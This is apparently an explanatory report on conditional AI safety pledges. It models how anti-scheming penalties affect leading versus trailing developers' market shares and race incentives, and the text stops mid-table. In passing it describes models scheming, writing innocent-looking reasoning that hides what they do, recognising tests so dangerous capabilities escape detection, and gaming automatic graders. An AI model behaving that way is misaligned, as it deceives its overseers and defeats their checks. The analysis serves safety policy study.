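# How leading and trailing AI developers value costly conditional safety pledges differently

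## What is a costly conditional safety pledge, and how large are today's leads?

A conditional safety pledge is a promise by an AI developer to adopt a costly safety practice if its rivals, or enough of them, adopt it too. For example, a company might find a training method that makes its models slightly less capable but also less likely to scheme, which means hiding their aims from their developers while pursuing them. The company won't adopt the method alone, since customers could move to a rival whose models are more capable and perhaps no safer. Instead, it pledges to adopt the method if the other frontier companies do.

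The company's capability penalty is the capability it gives up, and how much the penalty matters depends a good deal on how the company compares with other developers. A lead, or gap, is the difference in capability between two developers, measured in index points or months. The leader is the developer with the most capable models at a given time. Every developer behind it is a laggard, close or distant depending on the size of the gap. These positions change quickly. OpenAI was the leader in September 2026 and a laggard for part of November.

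Several developers could each make a conditional pledge and then keep waiting for one another. A threshold agreement addresses this problem with a set of conditional pledges that takes effect only when a stated number or list of developers has joined, for example any four of the six largest, or three named companies. Signatories incur the penalty only once the agreement takes effect, and then all of them do. A developer is pivotal if the agreement cannot take effect without its signature. A developer that refuses to join, or delays to get better terms, is a hold-out.

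Most of what developers have published so far differs from a conditional pledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Most such initiatives remain voluntary. "If-then" commitments are common in this area: the developer promises to apply some safeguard if its own model reaches a dangerous capability. In a conditional pledge, the condition concerns rivals instead, although some written policies mix the two.

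### Four forms of penalty

"Less capable" can mean several things, and they behave differently enough that a pledge should state which one it has in mind.

The simplest kind of loss is a fixed drop in capability. Today's reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can read it for signs of scheming. If the developer also rewards or punishes that reasoning during training, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent but no longer matches what it does. One anti-scheming practice is therefore to score only the model's answers or actions. The developer then loses a way to steer the model towards shorter or better reasoning. Suppose this lowers every adopting developer's score by three points on an index where the frontier gains about 14 points a year. The leader and the laggard each lose the same amount once, then improve as fast as before.

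A proportional drop is the loss of a fraction of some gain. Many training tasks have automatic graders, and a model can sometimes satisfy the grader without doing the task. Repeatedly rewarding this may teach deception, so a careful developer could remove the doubtful tasks and lose whatever the model would have learned from them. If each developer loses a tenth of the year's progress this way, one that would have gained 14 points loses 1.4, and one that would have gained 8 loses 0.8. The developer that uses this kind of training most loses the most, and it may or may not be the leader.

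A delay postpones a model's use without reducing its capability. A developer might hold every new model for two months of scheming tests before anyone uses it, inside the company or outside. The disadvantage to the developer depends on how fast everyone else is moving in the meantime and how much the tests can reveal in two months. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This is one reason to want changes in training as well as more testing.

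The fourth form is a share of computing power or staff. A developer could run a second model throughout training to read the first one's reasoning, on chips that would otherwise have gone into training, or move a tenth of its researchers from capability work to the study of scheming. Giving up a constant share of its chips probably leaves the developer a roughly constant distance behind where it would have been. Having fewer capability researchers may slow the rate of improvement itself, so the shortfall grows. A developer that improves by 12.6 points a year instead of 14 is 1.4 points behind after one year and 2.8 after two.

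A rich developer can also trade one form for another. It might respond to a fixed drop in its model's scores by using more computing power until they recover, which turns the penalty into a financial cost. The four forms do not all affect market shares in the same way.

### What the practices cost

The three points, the tenth and the two months above are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic and aren't based on any measurement. The most useful measurement would be how far anti-scheming training sets a developer back, in index points or months, but the argument about who would sign has to be made without it.

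A developer could measure the penalty by training two models that differ only in the practice and scoring both on the same tests. At the frontier, this means paying for a very large training run twice, and the developer has commercial reasons to keep the result private. Smaller models are cheaper to compare, but a penalty found in a small model may not carry over to a large one.

Public information about two recent products comes close to showing how much safeguards reduce a model's performance, but doesn't isolate the effect. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' own announcements, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Scores for both on the same test would show the effect of those safeguards. The roundup instead reports that Mythos 5.2 found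 10.2% more software vulnerabilities than an older model, Claude Opus 5.5, in an internal Anthropic test, which mixes the effect of the safeguards with the effect of a newer model. These safeguards are also meant to prevent misuse by customers, which is different from training a model against scheming.

We can better estimate the effect of giving up computing power, because there are published estimates of how much capability it provides. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. If a developer gives up a share *s* of its training compute, the remainder is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), and software progress makes up for that after ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln 6 years. Giving up a tenth of its compute would therefore delay the developer by about three weeks.

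A second estimate comes from the gap between the United States and China. According to *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which translates into a capability lead of about seven months. Under the sixfold rule, the same advantage would amount to about 15 months. The rule gives a longer lead partly because it counts only software progress. Developers also add chips each month, so a given shortage equals fewer months of actual progress. Chinese developers may also catch up faster by learning from what the leaders publish and sell, which a leader can't do. The table applies both rates.

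| Share of training compute given up | Loss at the sixfold rate | Loss if tenfold equals seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 months, 0.8 points | 0.3 months, 0.4 points |
| 25% | 1.9 months, 2.2 points | 0.9 months, 1.0 points |
| 50% | 4.6 months, 5.4 points | 2.1 months, 2.5 points |

These figures are rough and assume that a rule fitted to large differences also holds for small ones, but they give a sense of scale. Diverting a tenth of training compute to watching for scheming appears to set a developer back by less than a point at either rate. A leader would have to divert between 23% and 43% of its training compute to lose a two-point lead.

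### How large the leads are

The points in the table are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compiles from many benchmarks. The index uses results from models that took several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is, and gives every model a single score. According to Globaia, a site that charts the results, the scale is linear but arbitrary. It is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A "2% drop" in a score is therefore meaningless, and a proportional penalty has to be a share of something else, such as a year's gain.

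Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. That is about 1.2 points a month, or one point every 26 days or so. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A two-month delay equals 1.3 points of progress at 8 points a year and 2.3 at 14, so a pledge to delay for a fixed number of months gives up more points as the field speeds up.

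In September 2026, the two leading developers were two points apart on Epoch's index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Epoch has also published scores of 167 and 165 for the two models, which is the same gap. Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move older scores by a few points.

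Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that it scored a record 174 on the index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, gives it the same score as Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), an Epoch report, treats them as the top two models. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI's best public model thus fell from about eight points to zero in eight days.

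The table sets these leads beside some earlier ones from Epoch's scores, with the months worked out at 14 points a year.

| Date | Leader's best public model | Rival's best public model | Lead in points | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI), 150.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), 161.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), 155.9 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
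| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 162.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 166 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 164 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 174 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 166 | 8 | 6.9 |
| 17 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 174 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), level | 0 | 0 |

A measured lead changes only when a developer releases a new model. Some of these leads are also smaller than the error in the scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and the one for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9. These intervals overlap so much that the order of the two models in June was close to a guess.

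Models also don't stay in front for long. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the frontier rises by just under two points in that time.

That figure is for individual models. Developers stay in the lead longer, because a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. Of the 13 record-setting models in Epoch's table between September 2024 and June 2026, ten came from OpenAI. The lead passed from one company to another only five times in those 21 months, and OpenAI held it three times for about half a year or more: from September 2024 to March 2025, from April to November 2025, and from December 2025 to June 2026. The company's time in the lead is what matters for a pledge, because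 the company is the one making it.

The gaps are wider for developers further back. At the end of July 2026, when Fable 5 still held the record, Google's best score was 6.7 months behind it, Meta's 7.0 and xAI's 7.4. The French developer Mistral was about 17 months behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closer than some of these. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, which is 5.2 points or 4.4 months below Fable 5. Release dates give a similar gap without using the trend, since OpenAI first passed 157.3 with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, a little over four months before Kimi K3 came out.

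### Setting the penalty against the lead

With September's two-point lead and the assumed three-point penalty, a leader that adopts the practice when its close rival does not finishes one point behind. It gives up about 2.6 months of progress, while its lead was worth 1.7 months. If both adopt it, both drop three points and the leader keeps its two-point lead. For the leader, the whole value of the condition is the difference between those two outcomes.

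Losing the same three points would not change a distant laggard's rank. A developer eight points behind the leader would be eleven behind if it adopted the practice alone. It has no lead to protect, though it may still lose sales to similarly ranked competitors.

These comparisons don't depend on how many months a point represents, but that conversion may already be out of date. The record rose 24 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year. At that rate, a two-point lead lasts about five and a half weeks instead of seven and a half. Anthropic's best score rose 11.5 points in the five months after June, close to twice the long-run rate, although a refit of the index during that period could account for some of the rise.

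### What public scores miss

Lee also computes the index for separate fields, which can show differences that the overall score hides. In September, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167, so each company could fairly have called itself the leader in a field. An anti-scheming practice might also lower scores more in one field than in another, so a developer that lost three points overall could lose six in the field where it earns its money.

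Another index gives a slightly different order for November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second, three points behind Fable 5.2 by Zvi's figure, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 close behind. These points are on a different scale from Epoch's, so the rate of 14 a year does not apply to them. The same article shows how quickly a cost advantage disappears. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored 57, matching September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. A safety practice that made a model reason at greater length without changing its score would raise that cost. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Hong's group gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

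The larger difficulty is that developers have unreleased models. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was withholding a model called Mythos. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged the two about equally good at carrying out a cyberattack, with GPT-5.5 perhaps slightly worse. Epoch's table has no April entry for Mythos. Anthropic's best model there was Claude Opus 4.7, 2.7 points below GPT-5.5, so a rival relying on public scores would have concluded that OpenAI led by more than two months. This comparison covers only cyberattacks, so it does not prove that Anthropic was ahead overall, but it does make the public gap doubtful.

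Something similar may have happened in the autumn. On 7 November, Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved an 18-year-old conjecture in quantum computing. That model may have been Fable 5.2, which came out two days later, or a better one that Anthropic still hasn't released. Outsiders can't tell which, and the two possibilities imply different leads.

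Developers' statements about their own standing are not a safe substitute for independent scores. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, said in April that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, Transformer reported. Epoch gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a score of 149.2, but GPT-5 had exceeded that score eight and a half months earlier.

OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time, according to Zvi in *AI #197*, and suggested that the figure could help with pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and a base model is a model before the later training that turns it into a product. If every developer published the figure promptly, rivals could follow progress that never appears on a public benchmark. They would still learn little about how much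 a developer gives up by, for example, leaving a model's written reasoning alone, because that practice applies to the later training, after perplexity is measured.

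## When does the same penalty cost the leader more than a laggard?

When a safety practice weakens a developer's model and rivals don't adopt it, the developer loses customers, and a leader may also lose first place. A laggard can lose most of its customers without changing rank. Whether the leader loses more depends on how customers respond to capability and on how we measure the loss.

The example that follows is the reference's own illustration and describes no real companies. Four developers, A, B, C and D, have capabilities of 10, 9, 7 and 4. A is the leader, B is close behind it and D is distant. Each developer's market share depends on all four capabilities:

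share = exp(own capability) / sum of exp(capability) over all four developers

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power *x*, so each extra unit of capability multiplies a developer's sales relative to any rival's by about 2.72. The formula gives A 70.4% of the market, B 25.9%, C 3.5% and D 0.2%.

Economists call this a logit model. Each customer chooses one product, based partly on a quality that all customers agree about and partly on personal taste. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui 2025) fits a more detailed logit model to votes on LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Users tended to prefer answers from models with higher benchmark scores, which supports making sales depend on capability. Their tastes also varied a good deal from task to task, which the simple formula leaves out. A unit in the example is not a point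 on Epoch's index, and there is no reason to expect one index point to multiply sales by 2.72.

### One developer accepts the penalty alone

Suppose one developer adopts a practice that lowers its capability by 2, while the other three change nothing. The table gives the result for each developer in turn.

| Developer acting alone | Share before | Share after | Loss in percentage points | Loss as part of its own share | Rank |
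|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.4% | 24.4% | 46 | 65% | First to second |
| B | 25.9% | 4.5% | 21 | 83% | Second to level with C |
| C | 3.5% | 0.5% | 3.0 | 86% | Still third |
| D | 0.17% | 0.02% | 0.15 | 86% | Still fourth |

Under this formula, a penalty of any size costs the leader the most percentage points of market share but the smallest proportion of its own business. If a developer has share *s* and accepts a penalty *p*, and *k* stands for 1 − exp(−*p*), it loses *s*(1 − *s*)*k* / (1 − *sk*) of the whole market and (1 − *s*)*k* / (1 − *sk*) of its own share. D's rivals supply nearly all of the denominator in the share formula, so when D's own term shrinks by a factor of 7.4, its share shrinks by almost the same factor. A supplies most of the denominator itself, so when its term shrinks, the denominator shrinks too, and A's share falls by a smaller factor.

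A and B lose similar amounts when the penalty is small. With a penalty of 0.1, A loses 2.1 points and B loses 1.9. A leader also loses less when its lead is long. In a market with only two developers, a leader that is one unit ahead loses 46 points from a penalty of 2, but a leader that is five units ahead loses only 4 points, because it still leads by three units.

When A accepts the penalty alone, most of the customers it loses go to its closest rival, B. B gains 40 of the 46 points A loses, C gains between five and six, and D gains less than a third of a point. A therefore has much more reason to ask for a matching promise from B than from D.

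### Profit, survival and funding

The effect on profit depends on how many percentage points of market share a developer loses. If customers spend $100 billion a year in this market, A loses about $46 billion of revenue and D about $150 million. A would need a far larger benefit from the practice than D to make up for the loss. These figures exclude the shared risk, the chance of a catastrophe that harms every developer, which is the reason for adopting the practice.

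A developer with a less capable model may also have to lower its prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models, and found that each extra point on Artificial Analysis' index was associated with a price about 3.9% higher. On that pattern, a model scoring three points lower would sell for about 11% less. The models also differ in other ways, so this correlation may overstate what a developer would lose by making its own model slightly worse. The same percentage price cut costs the most money for the developer that sells the most.

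Survival depends on whether the remaining revenue covers fixed costs. In the same $100 billion market, C's revenue drops from $3.5 billion to $0.5 billion. If developing a competitive model costs $2 billion a year, C can pay for one out of sales before the penalty but not after it. A can still pay for one because it has $24 billion in revenue left. But A may have signed contracts for $40 billion of computing power because it expected to keep 70% of the market, in which case it is in trouble too. A laggard with a rich parent company might survive with almost no AI revenue.

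The proportional loss is probably the better guide to the next funding round. If investors value every developer at the same multiple of revenue, A's valuation falls by 65% and D's by 86%. But investors put money into a laggard mostly because it might catch up, so they may care less about this year's sales than about how much the practice slows it down.

### All four developers accept the penalty

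If all four developers in the reference's illustration lose 2 units, their market shares don't change, because every term in the formula shrinks by the same factor, exp(−2), which cancels out. If a developer takes the loss alone, A loses 46 percentage points of market share, while D loses 0.15. If only some rivals join A, its loss falls between 0 and 46 points.

A proportional drop instead narrows the leader's lead. If every developer gives up 20% of its capability, A loses 2 units, B 1.8, C 1.4 and D 0.8. A's lead over B shrinks from 1 unit to 0.8, and some of A's customers leave.

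| Developer | Share before | All lose 2 units | All lose 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.4% | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| B | 25.9% | 25.9% | 29.0% |
| C | 3.5% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| D | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

A loses nearly six points even though all its rivals have adopted the same rule. B gains the most points, and D's share triples but remains tiny. The example assumes a scale with a true zero, which Epoch's index lacks. But cutting each developer's yearly progress by a fifth would also narrow the gaps if the leader is improving fastest.

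The other forms of penalty fall between these two cases. A two-month delay sets a developer back by more points if it improves faster, so the delay shortens the lead when the leader is improving faster than the laggard. If both improve at the same rate, the delay doesn't change the gap. Giving up a fixed share of computing power probably sets developers of any size back by a similar number of points, so it is closer to a fixed drop.

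So far, we have assumed that every customer buys from one of the four. Real customers can also choose none of them, and the strongest evidence for this comes from model improvements. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked usage on OpenRouter after Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Demand for the new model rose quickly, with no matching drop for the comparable models he examined, and he suggests that the release expanded the market. If a better model can bring customers in, a general drop in capability could presumably drive some away.

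We can add this to the illustration by giving customers a fifth choice, buying nothing, with a value of 8. A then starts with 64% of all potential customers. When all four developers lose 2 units of value, A loses 23 percentage points of the potential market, B loses 8.5, C 1.1 and D 0.06. Each developer loses 36% of its own customers, so a matched penalty can cost the leader the most money without changing the developers' shares of actual sales.

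### The winner takes everything

Now suppose that the most capable of the four developers gets the whole market. With a penalty of 0.5, A keeps all its sales because its 9.5 still beats B's 9. A penalty of 2 lowers A to 8, so it loses all its sales to B. B, C and D have no sales to begin with, so they lose no current business by adopting the practice.

The share formula approaches this result as customers become more sensitive to capability. If we multiply every capability by 5 before applying the formula, A starts with 99.3% of the market. It then loses 7 percentage points with a penalty of 0.5, compared with 11 in the original example, and almost 99 with a penalty of 2, compared with 46. Whether the penalty is larger than the lead therefore matters more when customers care more about having the best model.

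A laggard has nothing to lose only when everyone already knows who will win. We can read the original shares as chances of taking the whole market if each developer's final capability includes some luck that follows the distribution the logit model assumes for taste. A then has a 70.4% chance of winning and B a 25.9% chance. Accepting the penalty alone would cut B's chance to 4.5%, so B would give up most of its chance of earning anything later, even though it earns nothing today. In this kind of race, A and B both have much to lose, while distant laggards such as D give up very little because their chances are already so small.

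*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, describes a similar race between two firms for a patent. Each firm's chance of making the discovery grows with experience, and one firm starts slightly earlier. Both would lose money if they kept competing until one of them succeeded, but either could make a profit alone. The early firm always has more experience, so it is the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. The later firm can foresee this and drops out at the start. Because even a tiny head start decides the race, a leader that used it up on a safety practice would lose an assured win.

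The result changes if the firm that starts later can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example with two stages of research, in which the trailing firm may finish the first stage before the leader does. That possibility may keep it competing, and a small head start is worth less. AI looks more like this version, since the lead on Epoch's index has changed many times and trailing developers have kept investing.

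At the other extreme, the leader has a safe lead. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would if it had no rival. A leader in that position could accept a modest penalty and lose only time. They also list efficiency at making progress among the factors that decide who wins, so a large enough penalty could let the laggard win.

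### Close competitors

Harris and Vickers's second model, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), adds luck to the race. In it, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort increases as the gap closes. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired people in laboratory races and also found that average effort was highest when players were tied. Effort is a rough sign of how much a competitor values a little more progress. By that measure, a penalty hurts both the leader and the laggard most when the race is close.

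*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models how a firm's profits depend on whether it leads or trails. Each industry in the model has two firms, which are either level or one technological step apart. A firm one step ahead sets its price just low enough to keep its rival out, and the rival makes no profit. If a step lets each worker produce 25% more, the leader keeps 20% of the industry's revenue as profit. When the two firms are level, their profits depend on how hard they compete. If they collude fully, they split that 20% between them, and if they compete fully on price, neither makes a profit.

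A one-step penalty would therefore cost the leader between half and all of its profit. The leader would lose the most where firms that are level compete hardest. The laggard would lose no current profit, though it would have further to go before it could earn any.

Competition also changes how much research each firm does. When level firms earn little, they try harder to get ahead, which Aghion and colleagues call the "escape-competition effect". A laggard tries less hard, because catching up would only bring it level with a tough competitor. With the 20% profit and a small chance of copying the leader for free (a rate of 0.1 in the model), moving from full collusion to full competition raises a level firm's rate of innovation from 0.36 to 0.54 and lowers the laggard's from 0.28 to 0.20. In a competitive industry, a safety practice that slows research therefore hurts level firms more than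 laggards, because level firms have more to gain from innovating quickly.

The same paper tests the model on patents from 311 firms in 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. At any given level of competition, industries whose firms were technologically close produced more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. This agrees with the model, but the evidence covers only patents, in industries that move much more slowly than AI. The model also fits AI badly in one respect. Its leader does no research, because the laggard automatically copies the leader's old technology whenever the leader moves ahead. AI leaders keep developing better systems, and each new one can restore a lead that a safety practice took away.

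### How much customers care about rank

Customers often use one model for almost everything. Demirer and colleagues found that among firms using more than one model on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, most still sent over 90% of their usage to a single one. But different customers choose different models. On OpenRouter in 2025, Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% around the middle, and xAI gained a large share in late August.

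Many of these customers weren't buying the most capable model. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. In December 2025, the best model scored above 0.7 on the intelligence index that Demirer and colleagues used, but about 90% of usage went to models that scored roughly 0.6 or less. A small drop in the best model's capability might not affect customers who use those weaker models at all.

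Customers also stayed with models that scored lower. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark, against 60.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode. The Google model also cost less than half as much per unit of input text. Yet Fradkin found that customers still used Claude more. Google restricted access to the model's first version, which may explain part of the difference. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, it mainly replaced Anthropic's previous Sonnet model and had no obvious effect on rivals. Under the logit formula, every rival should have lost customers in proportion to its size, so the formula may exaggerate how many customers A would lose to B after a penalty of 2.

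The effect of a penalty also depends on which capability it weakens. In Caoui's results, higher coding scores made answers more attractive to people with coding and mathematics questions, but less attractive to people who wanted help with writing or casual conversation. A safety practice that weakened only a model's coding could cost a developer that sells mainly to programmers a lot of revenue, but cost other developers almost nothing. These studies cover a small part of the market in 2024 and 2025, and an unusually large share of OpenRouter's customers are programmers. The studies are good evidence that customers value more than a model's rank, but they can't show how many customers a leader would lose today.

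### When the leader loses more on both measures

If rewards depended only on rank, the leader could lose more than a laggard, both in absolute terms and as a share of its business. In the reference's illustration, suppose first place always earns 70.4% of the market, second 25.9%, third 3.5% and fourth 0.2%, however large the gaps between developers. If A alone accepted a penalty of 2, it would fall to second place and lose 63% of its business. If B alone accepted it, B would tie with C, split the second and third shares equally, and lose 43%. C or D, accepting it alone, would keep its place and lose nothing.

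This result holds only if A's rivals don't match the penalty, since an equal drop for everyone would leave the order unchanged. The penalty must also exceed A's lead of 1. A lead can shrink below the penalty within days, as Anthropic's did in November under the assumed three-point penalty. Finally, rewards must depend on rank. If sales instead rise smoothly with capability, the laggards lose a larger proportion of their business.

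## Why do many race models make the leader the more careful developer?

So far we have counted the sales a developer loses by adopting a safety practice, but not the shared risk. If a catastrophe would hurt everyone, a developer gains less by being first with an unsafe system. The leader can give up part of its lead to make its system safer and still finish first, while a laggard may have to skip safety work to have any chance of winning.

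This is why the leader is the more careful developer in several models of technology races. How careful it can be depends on the size of its lead and on how the laggard responds.

### Spending a lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, there is a disaster and every team gets a payoff of 0.

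A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if a rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage (Armstrong and colleagues call it enmity). The teams don't care who wins if *W* is 0, and a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster if *W* is 1.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − *W*)*s*. It is content to stay behind as long as

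(1 − *W*)*s* ≥ *s* − *L*, which is the same as *s* ≤ *L* / *W*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it chooses a safety level of *L* / *W*, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and a winner's advantage of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up could win with a safety of just under 0.2, but it can expect the same 0.2, half the leader's 0.4, by staying behind. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up would overtake, because it could win with a safety of just under 0.4 and would expect only 0.3 from losing.

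| Lead | Leader's safety if *W* = 0.5 | Leader's safety if *W* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the laggard's safety in this situation is (1 − *W*)*L* / *W*. In the example, that is 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the leader. The difference equals the lead, so the leader uses its entire lead for extra safety.

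A smaller winner's advantage makes the leader safer, because the runner-up has less reason to overtake. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this to a pledge by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If each developer pledges half and values the donated money as highly as its own profits, the winner's advantage in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

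### Adding luck

Two evenly matched teams in this model take no precautions, and disaster is certain. This extreme result comes from assuming that the smallest edge in score decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck by making a developer's chance of winning depend on the difference in scores, through the same logit formula that we used for market shares. A number they call decisiveness sets how much a small difference matters.

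If we solve their equations for the same lead of 0.2 and winner's advantage of 0.5, with decisiveness at 10, the leader's safety is 0.53 and the laggard's is 0.41. The leader wins about 69% of the time. It is still more careful than the laggard, but it now uses only 0.12 of its 0.2 lead for extra safety, because any score it keeps improves its odds of winning. Evenly matched developers choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0. If decisiveness is 4 or less, they choose complete safety, since reducing it would barely improve their chances.

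Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, where developers that fall behind keep building and releasing models. Each side then gets less protection from its own precautions, and safety falls. If the winner and the loser contribute equally to the risk, *W* is 0.9 and neither side knows its own capability, safety is 45% lower than when only the winner's choice matters.

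### Not knowing who is ahead

A developer can use its lead to be more careful only if it has some idea that it is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also solve their model for teams that know their own capability but nobody else's. With two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + *W*, up to a maximum of 1. If *W* is 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6, and a team with 0.3 chooses 0.2. The more capable team is still more careful, because it is more likely to be ahead. But if the teams don't know their own capability either, the leader chooses the same safety level as everyone else.

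Ignorance can nevertheless make the race safer overall. The table gives the risk of disaster in a two-team race under two versions of the model. Capabilities range from 0 to 1 in the first version and from 0 to 2 in the second, so cutting safety does less to help a trailing team catch up in the second.

| What each team knows | *W* = 0.5, capabilities up to 1 | *W* = 1, capabilities up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
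| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

If teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from races in which both are weak, because each expects to be behind and cuts its safety. If they know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Which of these cases is more dangerous also depends on how much luck affects the outcome. In an example with *W* at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing both capabilities is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6.

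A leader that wrongly believes it is behind may act like a laggard. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of long-range missiles in the 1950s. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing them, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles in a hurry. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. AI developers could make the same error about rivals' unreleased models.

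### When a catastrophe is worse than losing

In both of these models, a catastrophe is never worse than the worst possible defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May, drop that assumption. They model two states that each decide once whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant work, or to race towards it. Five quantities matter:

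- *L* is the leader's lead in capability.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, as before, so a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of a catastrophe to each state. At *C* = 1, a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the more the result depends on luck.
- *s* is the safety of a state that races. The preprint sets it at 0.85, a 15% chance that the winner causes a catastrophe, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses has a safety of 1.

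A state that races while its rival pauses also gains 1 − *s*, or 0.15, in capability. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*L*/σ)). The preprint derives four thresholds, in which *B* stands for (1 − *s*)/σ. Each state pauses if *C* is above the relevant threshold. The last two columns give the thresholds' values for *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2.

| Who decides, and what the rival does | Threshold for *C* | Lead of 0.3 | No lead |
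|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 | Below 0 | 0.76 |
| Leader, if the laggard races | *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 | 0.16 | 2.16 |
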